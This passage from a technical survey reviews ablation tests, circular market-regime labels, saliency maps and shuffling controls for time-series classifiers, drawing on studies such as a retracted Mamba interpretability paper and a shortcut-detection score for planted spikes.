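Lee and colleagues measured the correlation between predicted and actual returns, averaged over ten training runs. On 171 Chinese shares, the full method, ReVol, reached 0.048. The correlation fell to 0.035 without the step that puts back the quantities removed by normalisation, so those quantities were of some use. It fell to 0.002 without the normalisation itself. The test period came after the training period, and a network that had learned from the training period's trend and volatility would be misled if both had changed. However, the same type of network without any part of ReVol reached 0.013, so the 0.002 also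 reflects how badly the rest of the method works when one part is missing. This is a general hazard of ablating components designed to work together.

They also tried RevIN, which z-normalises each window.

| Market | Network alone | With RevIN | With ReVol |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.016 | 0.010 | 0.018 |
| China | 0.013 | 0.030 | 0.048 |
| United Kingdom | −0.004 | 0.013 | 0.095 |
| Korea | 0.006 | 0.023 | 0.035 |

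RevIN raised the correlation in three markets and lowered it in the United States. Even without RevIN, the network received prices as ratios, such as today's close divided by yesterday's, so its input never included the absolute price. RevIN probably removed the average and spread of those ratios. The correlations are all small, and differences of 0.006 may well be due to chance.

*Early Rug Pull Warning for BSC Meme Tokens* (2026) uses a random forest classifier with three groups of features to warn of rug pulls. In a rug pull, the people behind a new cryptocurrency token take the investors' money and abandon the token. The score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier.

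| Features removed | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.919 | |
| Trading behaviour | 0.734 | −0.184 |
| Accounts taking part | 0.861 | −0.057 |
| The token's contract | 0.926 | +0.008 |

The trading features clearly add information that the other two groups cannot replace, but this ablation does not show whether they would be enough on their own. The other two groups may also overlap with each other, which removing one group at a time would hide. The slight gain from dropping the contract feature is weak evidence that the feature does harm, since a difference this small could arise by chance.

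*Classification-Based Analysis of Price Pattern Differences Between Cryptocurrencies and Stocks* (2025) reports a keep-only test on classifiers that had to tell cryptocurrencies from stocks by their prices. Models that received only the closing price did almost as well as models that also received the opening, highest and lowest prices. The paper concludes that the closing price contains most of the necessary information. The result shows that the closing price is nearly sufficient for the task, but the four prices move closely together, so one of the others might have done just as well, and a model trained on all four might hardly use the closing price. The result also leaves open whether the classifiers used the level of the closing price, its volatility or the order of its movements, because the closing-price series contains all three.

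## Labels computed from the inputs: a market-regime study

Most of the ablations above measured performance against labels that came from outside the classifier's inputs, such as the activity a person was performing. But nobody directly observes whether a day belongs to a bear market, so researchers compute market-regime labels, usually from returns and volatility. These labels are circular if the classifier receives the same or closely related quantities, because it can then score perfectly by repeating the calculation.

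Computed regime labels are common. *Bitcoin Price Direction Prediction via Regime-Aware Multi-Modal Fusion* (2026) divides the market into two regimes at the median of recent volatility. *Internalizing Investment Mandates* (2026) derives three regimes from eight measures of market stress and gives the result to a portfolio model as an input. Both uses are acceptable, because circularity is a problem only when someone treats a model's ability to recover the label as evidence that it has learned something. A computed label is not circular if the calculation uses information the classifier never receives. For example, the up, flat and down labels in the order-book example depend on future prices, so no rule applied to the input window can reproduce them exactly.

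Suppose we relabel the windows in the worked example, calling a window B whenever its mean is above 0.5. The level classifier would be right every time, because it applies the same rule. The order classifier would still be right about 99.4 percent of the time, because smooth windows nearly always have a low mean. But smoothness would add nothing for a classifier that already used the mean.

### How a circular label differs from a shortcut

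A circular cue meets the first two premises for a shortcut, because it predicts the label and does so because of how the labels were produced. It doesn't meet the third, because the formula stays the same and the cue will keep predicting the label wherever the same inputs are available. Sensor drift would stop identifying the gases if they were recorded in a different order, but a change in the market can't make a label disagree with the formula that computed it. The problem with a circular cue is that a high score shows only that the model can reproduce a formula the researchers already had.

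Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler (2023), in *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling*, call such inputs defining features. They distinguish them from shortcuts and also from leaks, which give a model information it shouldn't have. A doctor may legitimately use the measurements that define a disease. The problem comes from using them twice, as inputs and in the label. (Other researchers use "leakage" more broadly. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards, warns that any input that is a proxy for the outcome can cause it.)

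One of the labels Hagmann and colleagues studied is a standard liver score from 0 to 4, which depends only on which of five ranges a patient's bilirubin falls into. A neural network given 43 measurements from intensive-care patients reproduced the score with 97 percent accuracy. When they replaced bilirubin in the test data with its average, the network predicted 0 in 99.7 percent of cases. Its accuracy fell to 76.3 percent, about the share of zeros in the data.

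To detect defining features, they fit a model that adds up a separate curve for each input. Without bilirubin, four other blood measurements explained 26 percent of the variation in the score. With bilirubin added, the model explained 100 percent, and the other four curves went flat. If bilirubin had only been strongly correlated with the label, the other measurements would still have explained some of the variation.

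A network can therefore ignore useful inputs when the feature that defines the labels is available. In *False perfection in machine prediction*, Hagmann and Riezler (2021) trained networks to find earlier patents relevant to a new one, with labels computed from citation records. A network that received the citation records had an F1 score of 100 percent, which fell to 0 when they blanked the records in the test data. Another network, trained without the records, reached 75.9 percent by using text similarity.

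Circular labels can also make comparisons between models misleading. *AquaSense-ICS* (2026) audits the first release of its own water-monitoring dataset, where the quality label was computed by applying thresholds to eight of the inputs. A random forest scored 0.99 and logistic regression 0.80, mainly because a forest can represent thresholds and logistic regression can't. On the current release, the forest scored 0.976 with a random split but only 0.341 when the test data came from a later period. The labelling rule was the same in both periods, so the forest had probably learned it only for the kinds of readings in its training data.

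*PaMIR* (2026), a collection of loan-default datasets, screens for circular labels partly by checking whether any one numeric column almost perfectly separates the classes. It rejected two candidate datasets because a feature revealed the label and a third because a rule had generated the label. The single-column check can miss a label computed from several columns, as market-regime labels often are.

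### The Mamba study

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) investigated a circular label in their own work. An earlier version of the paper had reported that a network's internal state revealed the market regime perfectly.

The network was a six-layer Mamba, a state space model with adjustable memory. In simplified form, each layer updates its running summary h by

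hₜ = e^(aΔₜ) hₜ₋₁ + Δₜ bₜ xₜ

where a is negative and the gate Δₜ depends on the current input. A large Δₜ makes the layer forget more of the old summary and take in more of the new value. Roy and colleagues wanted to know whether the gate and the summary behaved differently in bull, bear and sideways markets.

The study used daily data from 2004 to 2025 on 50 large companies in the S&P 500, along with economic indicators. Each window covered 60 trading days and originally had 33 channels, including returns, volatility and trading volume. The network's main task was to predict a share's return over the next five days. A second output, the regime head, learned to predict the market regime and had a weight of 0.1 in the training loss.

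Roy and colleagues computed the regime labels with a hidden Markov model, which assumes that each day belongs to one of a few unobserved states, that each state has its own typical values, and that the chance of moving to another state depends only on the current one. They fitted it to four daily series, all of which overlapped with the network's inputs: the return of the S&P 500, its 20-day volatility, the gap between ten-year and three-month interest rates, and the market's return above the risk-free rate. They called the state with the highest average return "bull" (50 percent of days), the one with the lowest "bear" (12 percent), and the third "sideways".

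These labels are also a poor test of whether a model uses temporal structure. Volatility can be estimated from the sizes of the returns, so a model could recover much of the label without using their order.

Roy and colleagues used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to examine the network's internal state. An SAE approximates a layer's activity as a weighted sum of a few patterns, here at most 32, from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each pattern, or SAE feature, corresponds to something recognisable, such as market stress. A classifier given only the last layer's SAE features recovered the regimes with an F1 of 1.00.

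The result passed the usual checks, but these could not expose the circularity. F1 stayed near 1 on a later period and on separate crises such as the 2008 crash, where the labels follow the same formula. F1 fell when the labels were random, but random labels break circular and genuine relationships alike.

### What remained under the controls

Roy and colleagues then removed three inputs: the interest-rate gap, the market's return above the risk-free rate, and the VIX, an index of expected volatility. They also switched off the regime head and chose companies that were in the index at the time rather than those in it today. F1 fell to 0.398. For comparison, they tested simpler methods and an untrained Mamba with random weights. They also added a regime label built from indicators that the network did not receive as inputs.

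| Method | Macro-F1, HMM label | Macro-F1, independent label |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on the raw inputs | 0.435 | 0.341 |
| SAE features, trained Mamba | 0.398 | 0.343 |
| SAE features, untrained Mamba | 0.364 | 0.314 |
| Linear classifier on Mamba's hidden state | 0.346 | 0.334 |
| LSTM | 0.269 | 0.347 |
| Random baseline | 0.077 | 0.315 |

On the HMM label, the trained network's features did worse than logistic regression on the raw inputs and only 0.034 better than those of a network that had learned nothing. On the independent label, every method was close to chance.

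The random baseline of 0.077 is too low to be a fair measure of chance, because guessing evenly among three labels gives a macro-F1 of at least about 0.17, whatever the mix of classes. The untrained network is a better reference point.

The controls also left some circularity, because the 20-day volatility of the S&P 500 is part of the label's definition and remained among the inputs. The independent label is therefore the cleaner test.

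The 0.6 fall in F1 is very large compared with the effect of more ordinary mistakes. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, measured how much several common errors inflate test scores. Three of them, including letting copies of test examples into the training data, raised the area under the ROC curve by an average of 1.5 to 2.4 percentage points. The comparison is only a rough one, because this is a different measure from F1 and Sharma did not test inputs that stand in for the label.

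### The two-by-two grid

Either the overlapping inputs or the regime head could have produced the perfect score, so Roy and colleagues compared all four combinations.

| | Overlapping inputs included | Overlapping inputs removed |
|---|---|---|
| Regime head on | 1.00 | about 0.37–0.40 |
| Regime head off | about 0.37–0.40 | 0.398 |

Neither the inputs nor the head had a noticeable effect alone. A plausible explanation is that the inputs contained the information needed to compute the regime label, and the head trained the network to compute it. Without the head, the network was trained only to predict returns, which would do little to make it compute the regime. The network could no longer compute the head's target when the inputs were removed.

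Removing either factor, the head or the inputs, eliminates the whole 60-point gain, so someone who tested only one would attribute all of it to that factor. In the worked example, by contrast, either cue was enough for the combined classifier.

The grid either removes all three inputs or keeps them all, so it can't show which of them mattered. The interest-rate gap is a plausible candidate because it changes slowly, as the regimes do, but testing this would require removing the inputs one at a time.

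### Ablating the network's internal features

Roy and colleagues had also argued that certain SAE features played a specific role in bear markets. They had chosen the features that differed most between regimes, set them to zero, and measured how much the layer's representation changed. For the revised paper, they repeated the measurement with features chosen in other ways.

| How they chose the features | Bear | Sideways | Bull |
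|---|---|---|---|
| Largest difference between regimes | 0.951 | 0.916 | 0.930 |
| Highest variance | 0.995 | 0.989 | 0.982 |
| Most often active | 0.963 | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| At random | 0.243 | 0.194 | 0.120 |

The second and third methods do not use the regime labels, yet their effects are at least as large, and they are large in all three regimes. A large effect is therefore not evidence that a feature is related to bear markets. The original test was also biased, because removing a feature chosen for being especially active in bear markets will have a larger effect there. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this circular analysis, or "double dipping", because it uses the same data to select the features and to test them.

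The first three rows may be similar because the three methods removed largely the same features. Only 67 features in the last layer were ever active, so if each method picked 50 of them, any two sets would share at least 33.

The random control is also less informative than it seems. If the random features came from the whole dictionary, most would never have been active, and removing them would change almost nothing. Drawing them at random from the active features would make a fairer comparison.

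Ablating all the active features in the last layer raised the network's squared prediction error by 0.122, from about 0.002. Ablating the same number of random features raised it by only 0.00002. But even before ablation, the network's predictions were slightly worse than always predicting the average return (R² = −0.008). The test therefore shows that the active features influence the output, but it doesn't show that they help predict returns.

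*Dissecting Chronos* (Mishra, 2026) illustrates why such controls matter. Mishra removed single SAE features from Chronos, a large pretrained forecasting model, in 392 experiments. The forecasts got worse every time, which Mishra took as evidence that every feature mattered. But in one series of 200 experiments, each removal raised the error by nearly the same amount (mean 2.37, standard deviation 0.03), and removing more features together, up to all 200, made almost no further difference. Most of the harm probably came from replacing the layer's activity with the SAE's imperfect copy, a step common to every experiment. Mishra could have tested this by making the replacement without removing any features.

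### The five withdrawn findings

The earlier paper had five main findings, and Roy and colleagues withdrew them all.

| Original finding | Result under the controls |
|---|---|
| SAE features identify the regimes perfectly | F1 of 0.398, and chance on the independent label |
| The gates of different layers specialise in crises, noise or trends | Average gate values differ by at most about 1 percent between bear and bull markets |
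| Some features form circuits specific to bear markets | Features chosen without the labels have large effects in every regime |
| Later layers contain features that respond to a single regime | Nearly all features respond to all three regimes in every layer |
| Mamba has 67 percent more regime features than a transformer | The two SAEs had received inputs of different sizes |

When the SAEs were the same size, Mamba's lead in the last comparison grew to 115 features against 20. But neither network could identify the independent regimes, so Roy and colleagues no longer interpret the difference as an advantage.

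The finding about gates also relied on a misleading significance test, which had flagged at least 497 of the 512 channels in each layer. With more than 200,000 windows, even tiny differences can look significant. The windows are far from independent. Consecutive windows for the same share overlap on 59 of their 60 days, all shares have the same regime label on a given day, and the regime changed only 97 times in the 4,647 days tested.

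The one remaining positive result is modest, with a few SAE features correlating with an index of financial stress (up to 0.79) and with official US recessions (up to 0.72), neither of which was an input. These features may only track volatility, which was an input and tends to rise in periods of stress. Choosing the strongest correlations from many features also makes them look stronger than they are.

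### What an untrained network can reveal

An untrained network is a useful control because random weights do not erase the information in the inputs. Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). A standard score for how well a short description fits each feature was often similar for trained and random models. They suggest that random networks may preserve structure already present in text.

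Roy and colleagues randomised the network but not the SAE, so they tested what the network had learned rather than whether the SAE described it well. Testing the SAE requires a separate control. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the language model intact but fixed parts of the SAE at or near random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones.

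The study's negative result is narrow because it comes from one model in one market. The network could not predict returns, so training may not have led it to represent regimes, and a network that predicted returns better might represent them. The independent label is also a weak test of what the network learned. Even logistic regression on the raw inputs could not predict that label, so the inputs may not contain enough information for any model to predict it.

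*What Do Foundation Models for Market Microstructure Learn?* (Acero, 2026) uses simulated markets to avoid both the circular label and the unpredictable target. The simulator's settings are known, and they influence the data without being computed from it. Acero trained transformers to predict the next order-book message, then used linear regressions on their internal activations to estimate the settings. The table gives the share of variation explained (R²).

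| Simulator setting | Trained network | Untrained network | 22 summary statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of traders who follow recent price moves | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| How quickly bursts of activity fade | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.42 |
| Average rate of messages | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

The trained network clearly beats both controls on the first two settings, which affect how events follow one another. The message rate depends only on the average gap between messages, and all three methods recover it well. Without the controls, the network's score of 0.98 on the message rate would have looked like the strongest evidence of learning in the table.

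## Saliency maps

The controls in the Mamba study could test only the inputs and features that the researchers had thought of removing. Researchers can make a saliency map without choosing what to remove, because it gives each channel at each time step in a window a score that estimates its influence on the model's output. A window with 100 steps and three channels gets 300 scores. Developers usually draw the scores as colours over the window and look for bright areas.

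A saliency map works well for a cue that occupies particular steps, such as a spike. But it has no single cell to represent a property of the whole window, such as its mean, or a relation between steps, such as smoothness. If a model uses one of these, the map divides the influence of that property or relation among individual steps, and the resulting pattern depends on the saliency method.

### Three ways to compute a map

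Let f(x) be the model's score for a class and xₜ the value at step t. The input gradient is

gₜ = ∂f/∂xₜ

The partial derivative of the score with respect to xₜ measures how fast the score changes when xₜ rises slightly and everything else stays the same. *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives the absolute value of this derivative as the basic measure of importance. Taking the absolute value discards the direction of the effect.

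A gradient describes only very small changes. If a network's output has levelled off, the gradient can be close to zero even at steps the network depends on. Integrated gradients address this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline window b to the actual window:

IGₜ = (xₜ − bₜ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xₜ (b + α(x − b)) dα

The baseline should contain no information about the class, and researchers usually choose all zeros or the average input. The scores for all the steps add up to f(x) − f(b), so each score is that step's share of the change in the model's output.

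Occlusion replaces part of the window with a fixed value c and measures the effect:

Oₜ = f(x) − f(x with xₜ replaced by c)

Occlusion applies feature ablation to one step or a short stretch of the sequence at a time, so the result again depends on the replacement value. It needs no gradients and therefore works on any model.

### Maps of the three classifiers

In the worked example, the level score is (mean − 0.5)/0.5. Each value has a weight of 1/100 in the mean, so the gradient is 0.02 at every step of every window, and the saliency map is flat.

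The order score is (0.25 − r)/0.25. Let dₜ be the distance of xₜ from the window mean, and D the sum of the squared distances, which is about 100. Apart from a tiny correction, the gradient is

gₜ = −4 (dₜ₋₁ + dₜ₊₁ − 2r dₜ) / D

The gradient at xₜ depends mainly on the two neighbouring values. If both neighbours are 1 above the mean and xₜ is at the mean, the gradient is −0.08, because raising xₜ would make the window smoother and so more like class A. If both are 1 below the mean, the gradient is +0.08. The map therefore changes sign irregularly along the window.

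The combined classifier adds the two scores, so its gradient is the sum of the other two.

| Gradient | Level | Order | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| At one step | 0.02 | mostly −0.1 to 0.1 | mostly −0.08 to 0.12 |
| Summed over a window | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Averaged over many windows | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Absolute value, averaged over many windows | 0.02 | 0.042 | 0.045 |

In a single map of the combined classifier, fluctuations more than twice as large hide the constant 0.02. The map looks much like the order classifier's, so most people would miss the influence of level. Averaging the signed maps of many windows cancels out the order part and reveals this influence, but averaging their absolute values does not.

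Adding a small constant to every value in a window changes the score by that constant times the sum of the gradients over the window. This sum is exactly 0 for the order classifier because r does not depend on the offset. The sum is therefore a quick test of whether a model responds to level. A model that used only the last value would also have a nonzero sum, but it would be easy to identify because all of its gradient would be at the last step.

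For the level classifier, the other two methods, integrated gradients and occlusion, give a scaled copy of the window instead of a flat map. With a baseline or replacement value of 0.5, both give scores of 0.02 × (xₜ − 0.5). High values therefore get high scores, and a developer could mistake a random peak for an event that the model had detected.

Integrated gradients have a different problem with the order classifier. In a constant window, r is 0/0, which is undefined, so an all-zero baseline gives no result. A neural network would produce some output for a constant window, but that output might not be neutral.

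### What a flat map can mean

A flat gradient map means that a small change has the same effect at every step. A model that uses the mean has a flat map, but so does a model that adds up a series of returns. The second model uses the net change in price, which depends on the order of the prices.

Averaging can also produce a flat map. The order classifier's average absolute gradient is about 0.042 at nearly every step because smoothness can appear anywhere in the window. A short pulse at a random position would have the same effect. A map close to zero everywhere may come from a network whose output has levelled off or one that ignores its input.

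Nor do all level-like features produce flat maps.

| What the model uses | Gradient map | Level-like? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Flat | Yes |
| Standard deviation | Proportional to each value's distance from the mean | Yes |
| Maximum | 1 at the highest value, 0 elsewhere | Yes |
| Share of values above zero | 0 almost everywhere | Yes |
| Last value | 1 at the last step, 0 elsewhere | No |
| Sum of returns | Flat | In returns, but not in prices |

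The maximum is the most misleading of these. Shuffling the window does not change it, but its map has a single bright step, as if the model had found an event.

A flat saliency map is a reason to test whether the model uses the input's level, for example by subtracting the mean, but it does not prove that the model does.

### Detecting an injected spike

Saliency maps are much better suited to detecting the spike that Ibarra and colleagues added at the first time step of one class's training windows. On GunPoint, the average gradient was spread over the whole window before they added the spike and concentrated around the spike's position afterwards.

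They turned this into an automatic test that needs no clean test data. For each class c, they average the gradient of the training loss L over the class's windows and take the absolute value:

δₜ = | average over class c of ∂L/∂xₜ |

The score is the largest of these values divided by their sum:

SAG(c) = max δₜ / Σ δₜ

The score ranges from 1/T, for a perfectly flat map over T steps, to 1, when all the gradient is at one step. Ibarra and colleagues report a shortcut if any class's score exceeds 0.15.

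They tested this on the 24 datasets where the spike had clearly misled the network, using versions with and without the spike. The score exceeded the threshold for the spiked class in 19 datasets (79 percent), and there were no false alarms on the clean versions. But the clean version of ItalyPowerDemand scored 0.1457, close to the threshold, so a larger collection could well produce false alarms. Its windows have only 24 steps, which raises the lowest possible score to 0.042.

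The score is less reliable at identifying which class contains the spike. In four of the spiked datasets, the class without the spike also exceeded the threshold. On SharePriceIncrease, a financial dataset, that class scored higher than the class with the spike (0.257 against 0.199). This is unsurprising with two classes because the absence of a spike is evidence for the other class, so the first step matters for both.

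The test would miss a level shortcut. The level classifier's loss gradient is the same at all 100 steps, so its score is 0.01, far below the threshold of 0.15. A flat map could exceed the threshold only if the window had six steps or fewer. The order classifier would score about 0.03, because random variation leaves some steps with a slightly larger average than others. So if the offset is a shortcut, the faulty classifier scores lower than the sound one.

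A score very close to the minimum, 1/T, might itself be a useful warning. In the published results, every clean network scored more than twice that minimum, so none had a nearly flat map.

The score also cannot distinguish a spike from a legitimate value that always appears at the same step, because both would concentrate the gradient there. It would probably miss a spike that appeared at a different step in each window, because averaging over the class would spread it out. Ibarra and colleagues aimed to detect shortcuts at a single fixed step, and their results support the method only for that purpose.

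### Cues that belong to no particular step

Frequency, trend and amplitude are also spread over the window. In *What about the Latent Space?*, Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi (2023) called such cues latent features and tested whether saliency methods can reveal them. They built artificial series by adding sine waves together. The label depended on a short pattern at a fixed or random position in four experiments, and on the frequency, phase (shift in time) or amplitude of the waves in the other six.

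The six kinds of classifier reached accuracies between 92 and 100 percent on amplitude. But when the label depended on a latent feature, integrated gradients and three other common methods did not produce maps that people could interpret. Poor classifiers therefore did not cause this failure, at least for amplitude.

The gradient of the standard deviation may explain this. Amplitude is mostly spread, which the standard deviation measures, so a model that uses amplitude may have a saliency map that rises and falls with the wave, as this gradient does. The peaks and troughs are then bright in both classes, and the map doesn't show that the model is using their height.

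*What about the Latent Space?* recommends trying several saliency methods first. If they all highlight one segment, the model has probably learned a local pattern. If the maps make no sense, the paper suggests a counterfactual explanation, which compares the window with a similar one from the other class. In the amplitude experiments, this comparison showed the difference in peak height. In the worked example, a similar window from the other class would differ in both mean and smoothness, so the comparison alone would not show which the model had used.

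Another remedy is to compute the map over something other than time steps. Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, extend integrated gradients to any invertible, differentiable transformation z = T(x) of the window. For real-valued components, the formula becomes

IGᵢ = (zᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂zᵢ dα

where b is now the transformed baseline, and the integral again follows a straight path, this time between the transformed windows. The model still receives the original window, and only the explanation changes.

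One example is a small convolutional network built by hand to separate waves of about 1 Hz from waves of about 4 Hz. Its saliency map over time steps has periodic peaks and explains little. The map over frequencies has a single peak at 1 Hz or 4 Hz, which matches the network's design.

The same idea removes much of the ambiguity of a flat map. A Fourier transform, which splits a window into waves of different frequencies, assigns the mean to frequency zero. With a constant baseline of 0.5, the level classifier's whole score is attributed to that component, whereas a model that used only smoothness would have no attribution there.

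Kechris and colleagues also applied their method to a network that estimates heart rate from a wrist sensor. In one window, the network's error was less than one beat per minute, and the map highlighted the heart's frequency and twice that frequency. In another, the error was nearly 27 beats per minute, and the map highlighted frequencies unrelated to the heart.

Deleting the 3 percent of frequency components with the highest scores changed the estimate by an average of 66 beats per minute, while deleting the top 3 percent of time steps changed it by only 10. This comparison favours frequencies, though, because removing one frequency alters every time step. Kechris and colleagues also warn that a badly chosen transformation can produce a clean-looking but misleading map.

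### How researchers test the maps

Researchers cannot check a saliency map unless they know which steps the model uses. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020) was an early attempt to work around this problem, using artificial data with known informative steps and channels. Even for networks with over 95 percent accuracy, most combinations of network and saliency method failed to identify those steps and channels reliably. On one dataset, the methods found the right time steps but not the right channels. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, objected that six of the seven datasets were really images with one axis treated as time.

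More recent benchmarks use data that looks more like a time series. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) generated 150-step windows of random noise and added a raised level, a pulse, a sine wave or a trend at a random position in each. The two classes differed in the added feature's size or length. They computed attributions with gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion for two kinds of convolutional network.

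Each map was evaluated in two ways. The first measured how well the highest scores matched the steps that contained the feature. The second compared how much the network's confidence fell after replacing the highest-scoring steps and after replacing the lowest-scoring ones. The two measures correlated only weakly and often gave different results for which class had the better maps.

In their test closest to a level shortcut, both classes had a stretch raised by 2, lasting 30 steps in one class and 60 in the other. The maps were hardly better than random at locating the longer stretch. A plausible reason is that the classes differ only in how much of the window is raised, so the steps outside the stretch are as informative as those inside.

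Neither measure would work for the level classifier. Every step matters equally, so there is no smaller set of steps for a map to find. To correct for the length of the feature, Baer and colleagues use the formula

(score − share of informative steps) / (1 − share of informative steps)

which becomes 0 divided by 0 when every step is informative. The second measure needs a ranking of the steps, which a flat map does not provide. If one breaks the ties at random, a correct flat map gets a score of about zero, as if it were useless.

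Retraining does not solve this either. *TimeSliver* (2026) keeps the steps with the highest scores, sets the others to zero in the training and test data, and retrains. In the worked example, a retrained level classifier would be right over 93 percent of the time even with ten steps chosen at random, so a good map could hardly do much better than a random one.

Differences in level between classes can also spoil a benchmark by giving the network an unintended cue. Baer (2026) warns in *xaitimesynth*, a software package for generating such tests, that a network may learn differences in simple statistics instead of the planted feature. In the package's example, one class contains a pulse, which raises the mean, and the other contains an oscillation, which on average does not. The example z-normalises the data, but this does not remove the skew that a pulse also gives the distribution of values.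 A network could use that skew, and a saliency map that correctly reflected this might score poorly.

Researchers still use both kinds of test. *CoLaX* (2026) compares maps with the informative steps where these are known, and otherwise measures how occlusion affects the classifier. In *Don't get me wrong*, Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2025) compared nine saliency methods on six real datasets using five measures, and found that none was consistently best.

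### Correcting a model through its map

If a map does reveal a shortcut, developers can use it to retrain the model. Kraus, Steinmann and colleagues (2025), in *Right on Time*, do this by asking someone to mark the steps that the model should not use. Let a be 1 at the marked steps and 0 elsewhere, and let e be a map computed with a version of integrated gradients. The training loss becomes

L = L(labels) + λ × average over windows of Σ (aₜ eₜ)²

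The first term rewards correct labels, the second penalises any influence of the marked steps, and λ sets their relative weight. For cues with no fixed position, Kraus and colleagues take the Fourier transform of the map and let the annotator mark frequencies instead.

They first planted shortcuts in the training data of four public datasets. In one version, they replaced a stretch of each window with a sine wave whose frequency depended on the class. In the other, they added such a wave to the entire window. The table gives a convolutional network's accuracy on test data without the shortcut.

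| Dataset | Trained without shortcut | Shortcut in one stretch | After feedback | Shortcut in whole window | After feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault Detection A | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| FordA | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| FordB | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Sleep | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.45 |

Feedback helped in every case but never restored full accuracy. When Sleep contained both planted shortcuts, feedback on only one left accuracy at 0.24 or lower, apparently because the network switched to the other. Feedback on both raised accuracy to 0.48.

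Kraus and colleagues then examined a shortcut they had not planted. They recorded the signal from a sensor on a press that stamps metal parts, and trained a network to recognise defective runs. The press can run at different speeds, such as 80 or 225 strokes per minute. Speed does not affect the quality of the parts, but it changes the forces and therefore the shape of the signal curve. If the normal and defective runs in the training data have different speeds, a network can classify them by speed.

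An expert marked the parts of the curve that vary most with speed, and the network's map was bright in two of them.

| Training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Speeds differ between classes, no feedback | 0.66 |
| Same, with feedback on some of the marked parts | 0.78 |
| Same, with feedback on all of them | 0.82 |
| Speeds matched between classes | 0.95 |

After the partial feedback, a new map showed the network using other marked parts, which is why the expert's full marking helped further. The results without feedback varied a lot between the five training runs (standard deviation 0.14), so the size of the gain is uncertain. Matching the speeds worked much better than feedback, perhaps because speed also affects unmarked parts of the curve, or because the marked parts contain some real evidence of defects that the penalty forces the network to ignore.

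The method can work with little annotation. In an experiment with planted shortcuts, marking 5 percent of the training windows gave clearly better results than marking none, and the results stayed good when up to 10 percent of the feedback was wrong. But the annotator still has to know which parts of the window are irrelevant.

Kraus and colleagues did not test a constant offset, and it is unclear whether their method could remove one. Marking time steps would not help, because the annotator would have to mark all of them, which would penalise every use of the window. Marking frequency zero seems more promising, but they compute frequencies from the saliency map, not from the window. The map's zero-frequency component is the sum of its scores. With standard integrated gradients, that sum is the difference between the model's outputs for the window and the baseline, whichever cue produced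 it. Their version multiplies by the absolute distance from the baseline, so the sum no longer measures exactly this difference, but it still may not isolate the window's level. Subtracting each window's mean before training would be simpler.

### Similar models with different explanations

An explanation can also change when a developer trains the same kind of model again. *Deep learning model fragility and implications for financial stability and regulation* (Kumar, Koshiyama and colleagues, 2023), a Bank of England staff working paper, describes many recurrent networks trained to predict share returns from daily data on 75 companies in the FTSE 100 index. The networks differed only in settings such as the learning rate, the number of hidden units and the random seed, which determines the starting weights. Kumar and colleagues estimated the importance of every input to each network with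 an approximation to Shapley values.

On a scale from 0 to 100, the baseline similarity between pairs of LSTM networks was 86.1 for predictions and 59.6 for explanations. For GRU networks, the figures were 85.0 and 52.0. Changing only the random seed lowered the similarity of explanations by a further 6 to 8 points.

The gap between the two figures is less informative than it seems, because each scale runs from 0 for the least similar pair of networks to 100 for the most similar. A few pairs with very different predictions would therefore make all the others look alike. The rankings are better evidence. One company's shares were the most important input in 12 percent of the most accurate networks and the least important in about 31 percent. Linear models, by contrast, gave stable explanations.

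Kumar and colleagues point out that a developer could exploit this variation by choosing, from many equally accurate models, the one whose explanation is most acceptable to end users or most likely to satisfy the firm's internal governance process. They also acknowledge that some of the variation may come from the approximation rather than the networks. Share returns tend to move together, so networks can weight individual companies very differently and still make similar predictions.

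Explanations can disagree without any of them being wrong. The level and order classifiers give the same label to at least 99.4 percent of windows in the original data, yet one has a flat gradient map and the other an irregular one, and both maps are correct. A map describes one trained model, so a developer who retrains the model has to compute a new map.

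## Shuffling controls and what each one destroys

A shuffling control tests whether a classifier uses the order of the time steps, which a saliency map cannot show directly. The researcher scrambles the steps within each window and compares the classifier's accuracy on the scrambled and original windows. This is a feature ablation that removes order. Most kinds of scrambling leave some temporal structure in place, so the result depends on which kind the researcher chooses.

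| Control | Preserves | Destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh permutation for each window | All level-like features | All temporal structure |
| One fixed permutation for all windows | Level-like features and position-locked values | Nearness in time |
| Shuffling within blocks | Level-like features and slow changes | Order inside each block |
| Shuffling the order of the blocks | Level-like features and order inside each block | Slow changes and positions |
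| Swapping the two halves | Level-like features and nearly all neighbours | Trend and positions |
| Scrambling timestamps only | The order of events and the set of time gaps | The match between gaps and events |
| Phase randomisation | Mean, standard deviation and power spectrum | The shape and position of events, and the rest of the histogram |

A fresh permutation gives every window its own random reordering, while a fixed permutation applies the same reordering to all of them. If a fixed permutation moves step 37 to position 5, it does so in every window, so a value locked to step 37 is just as informative at position 5.

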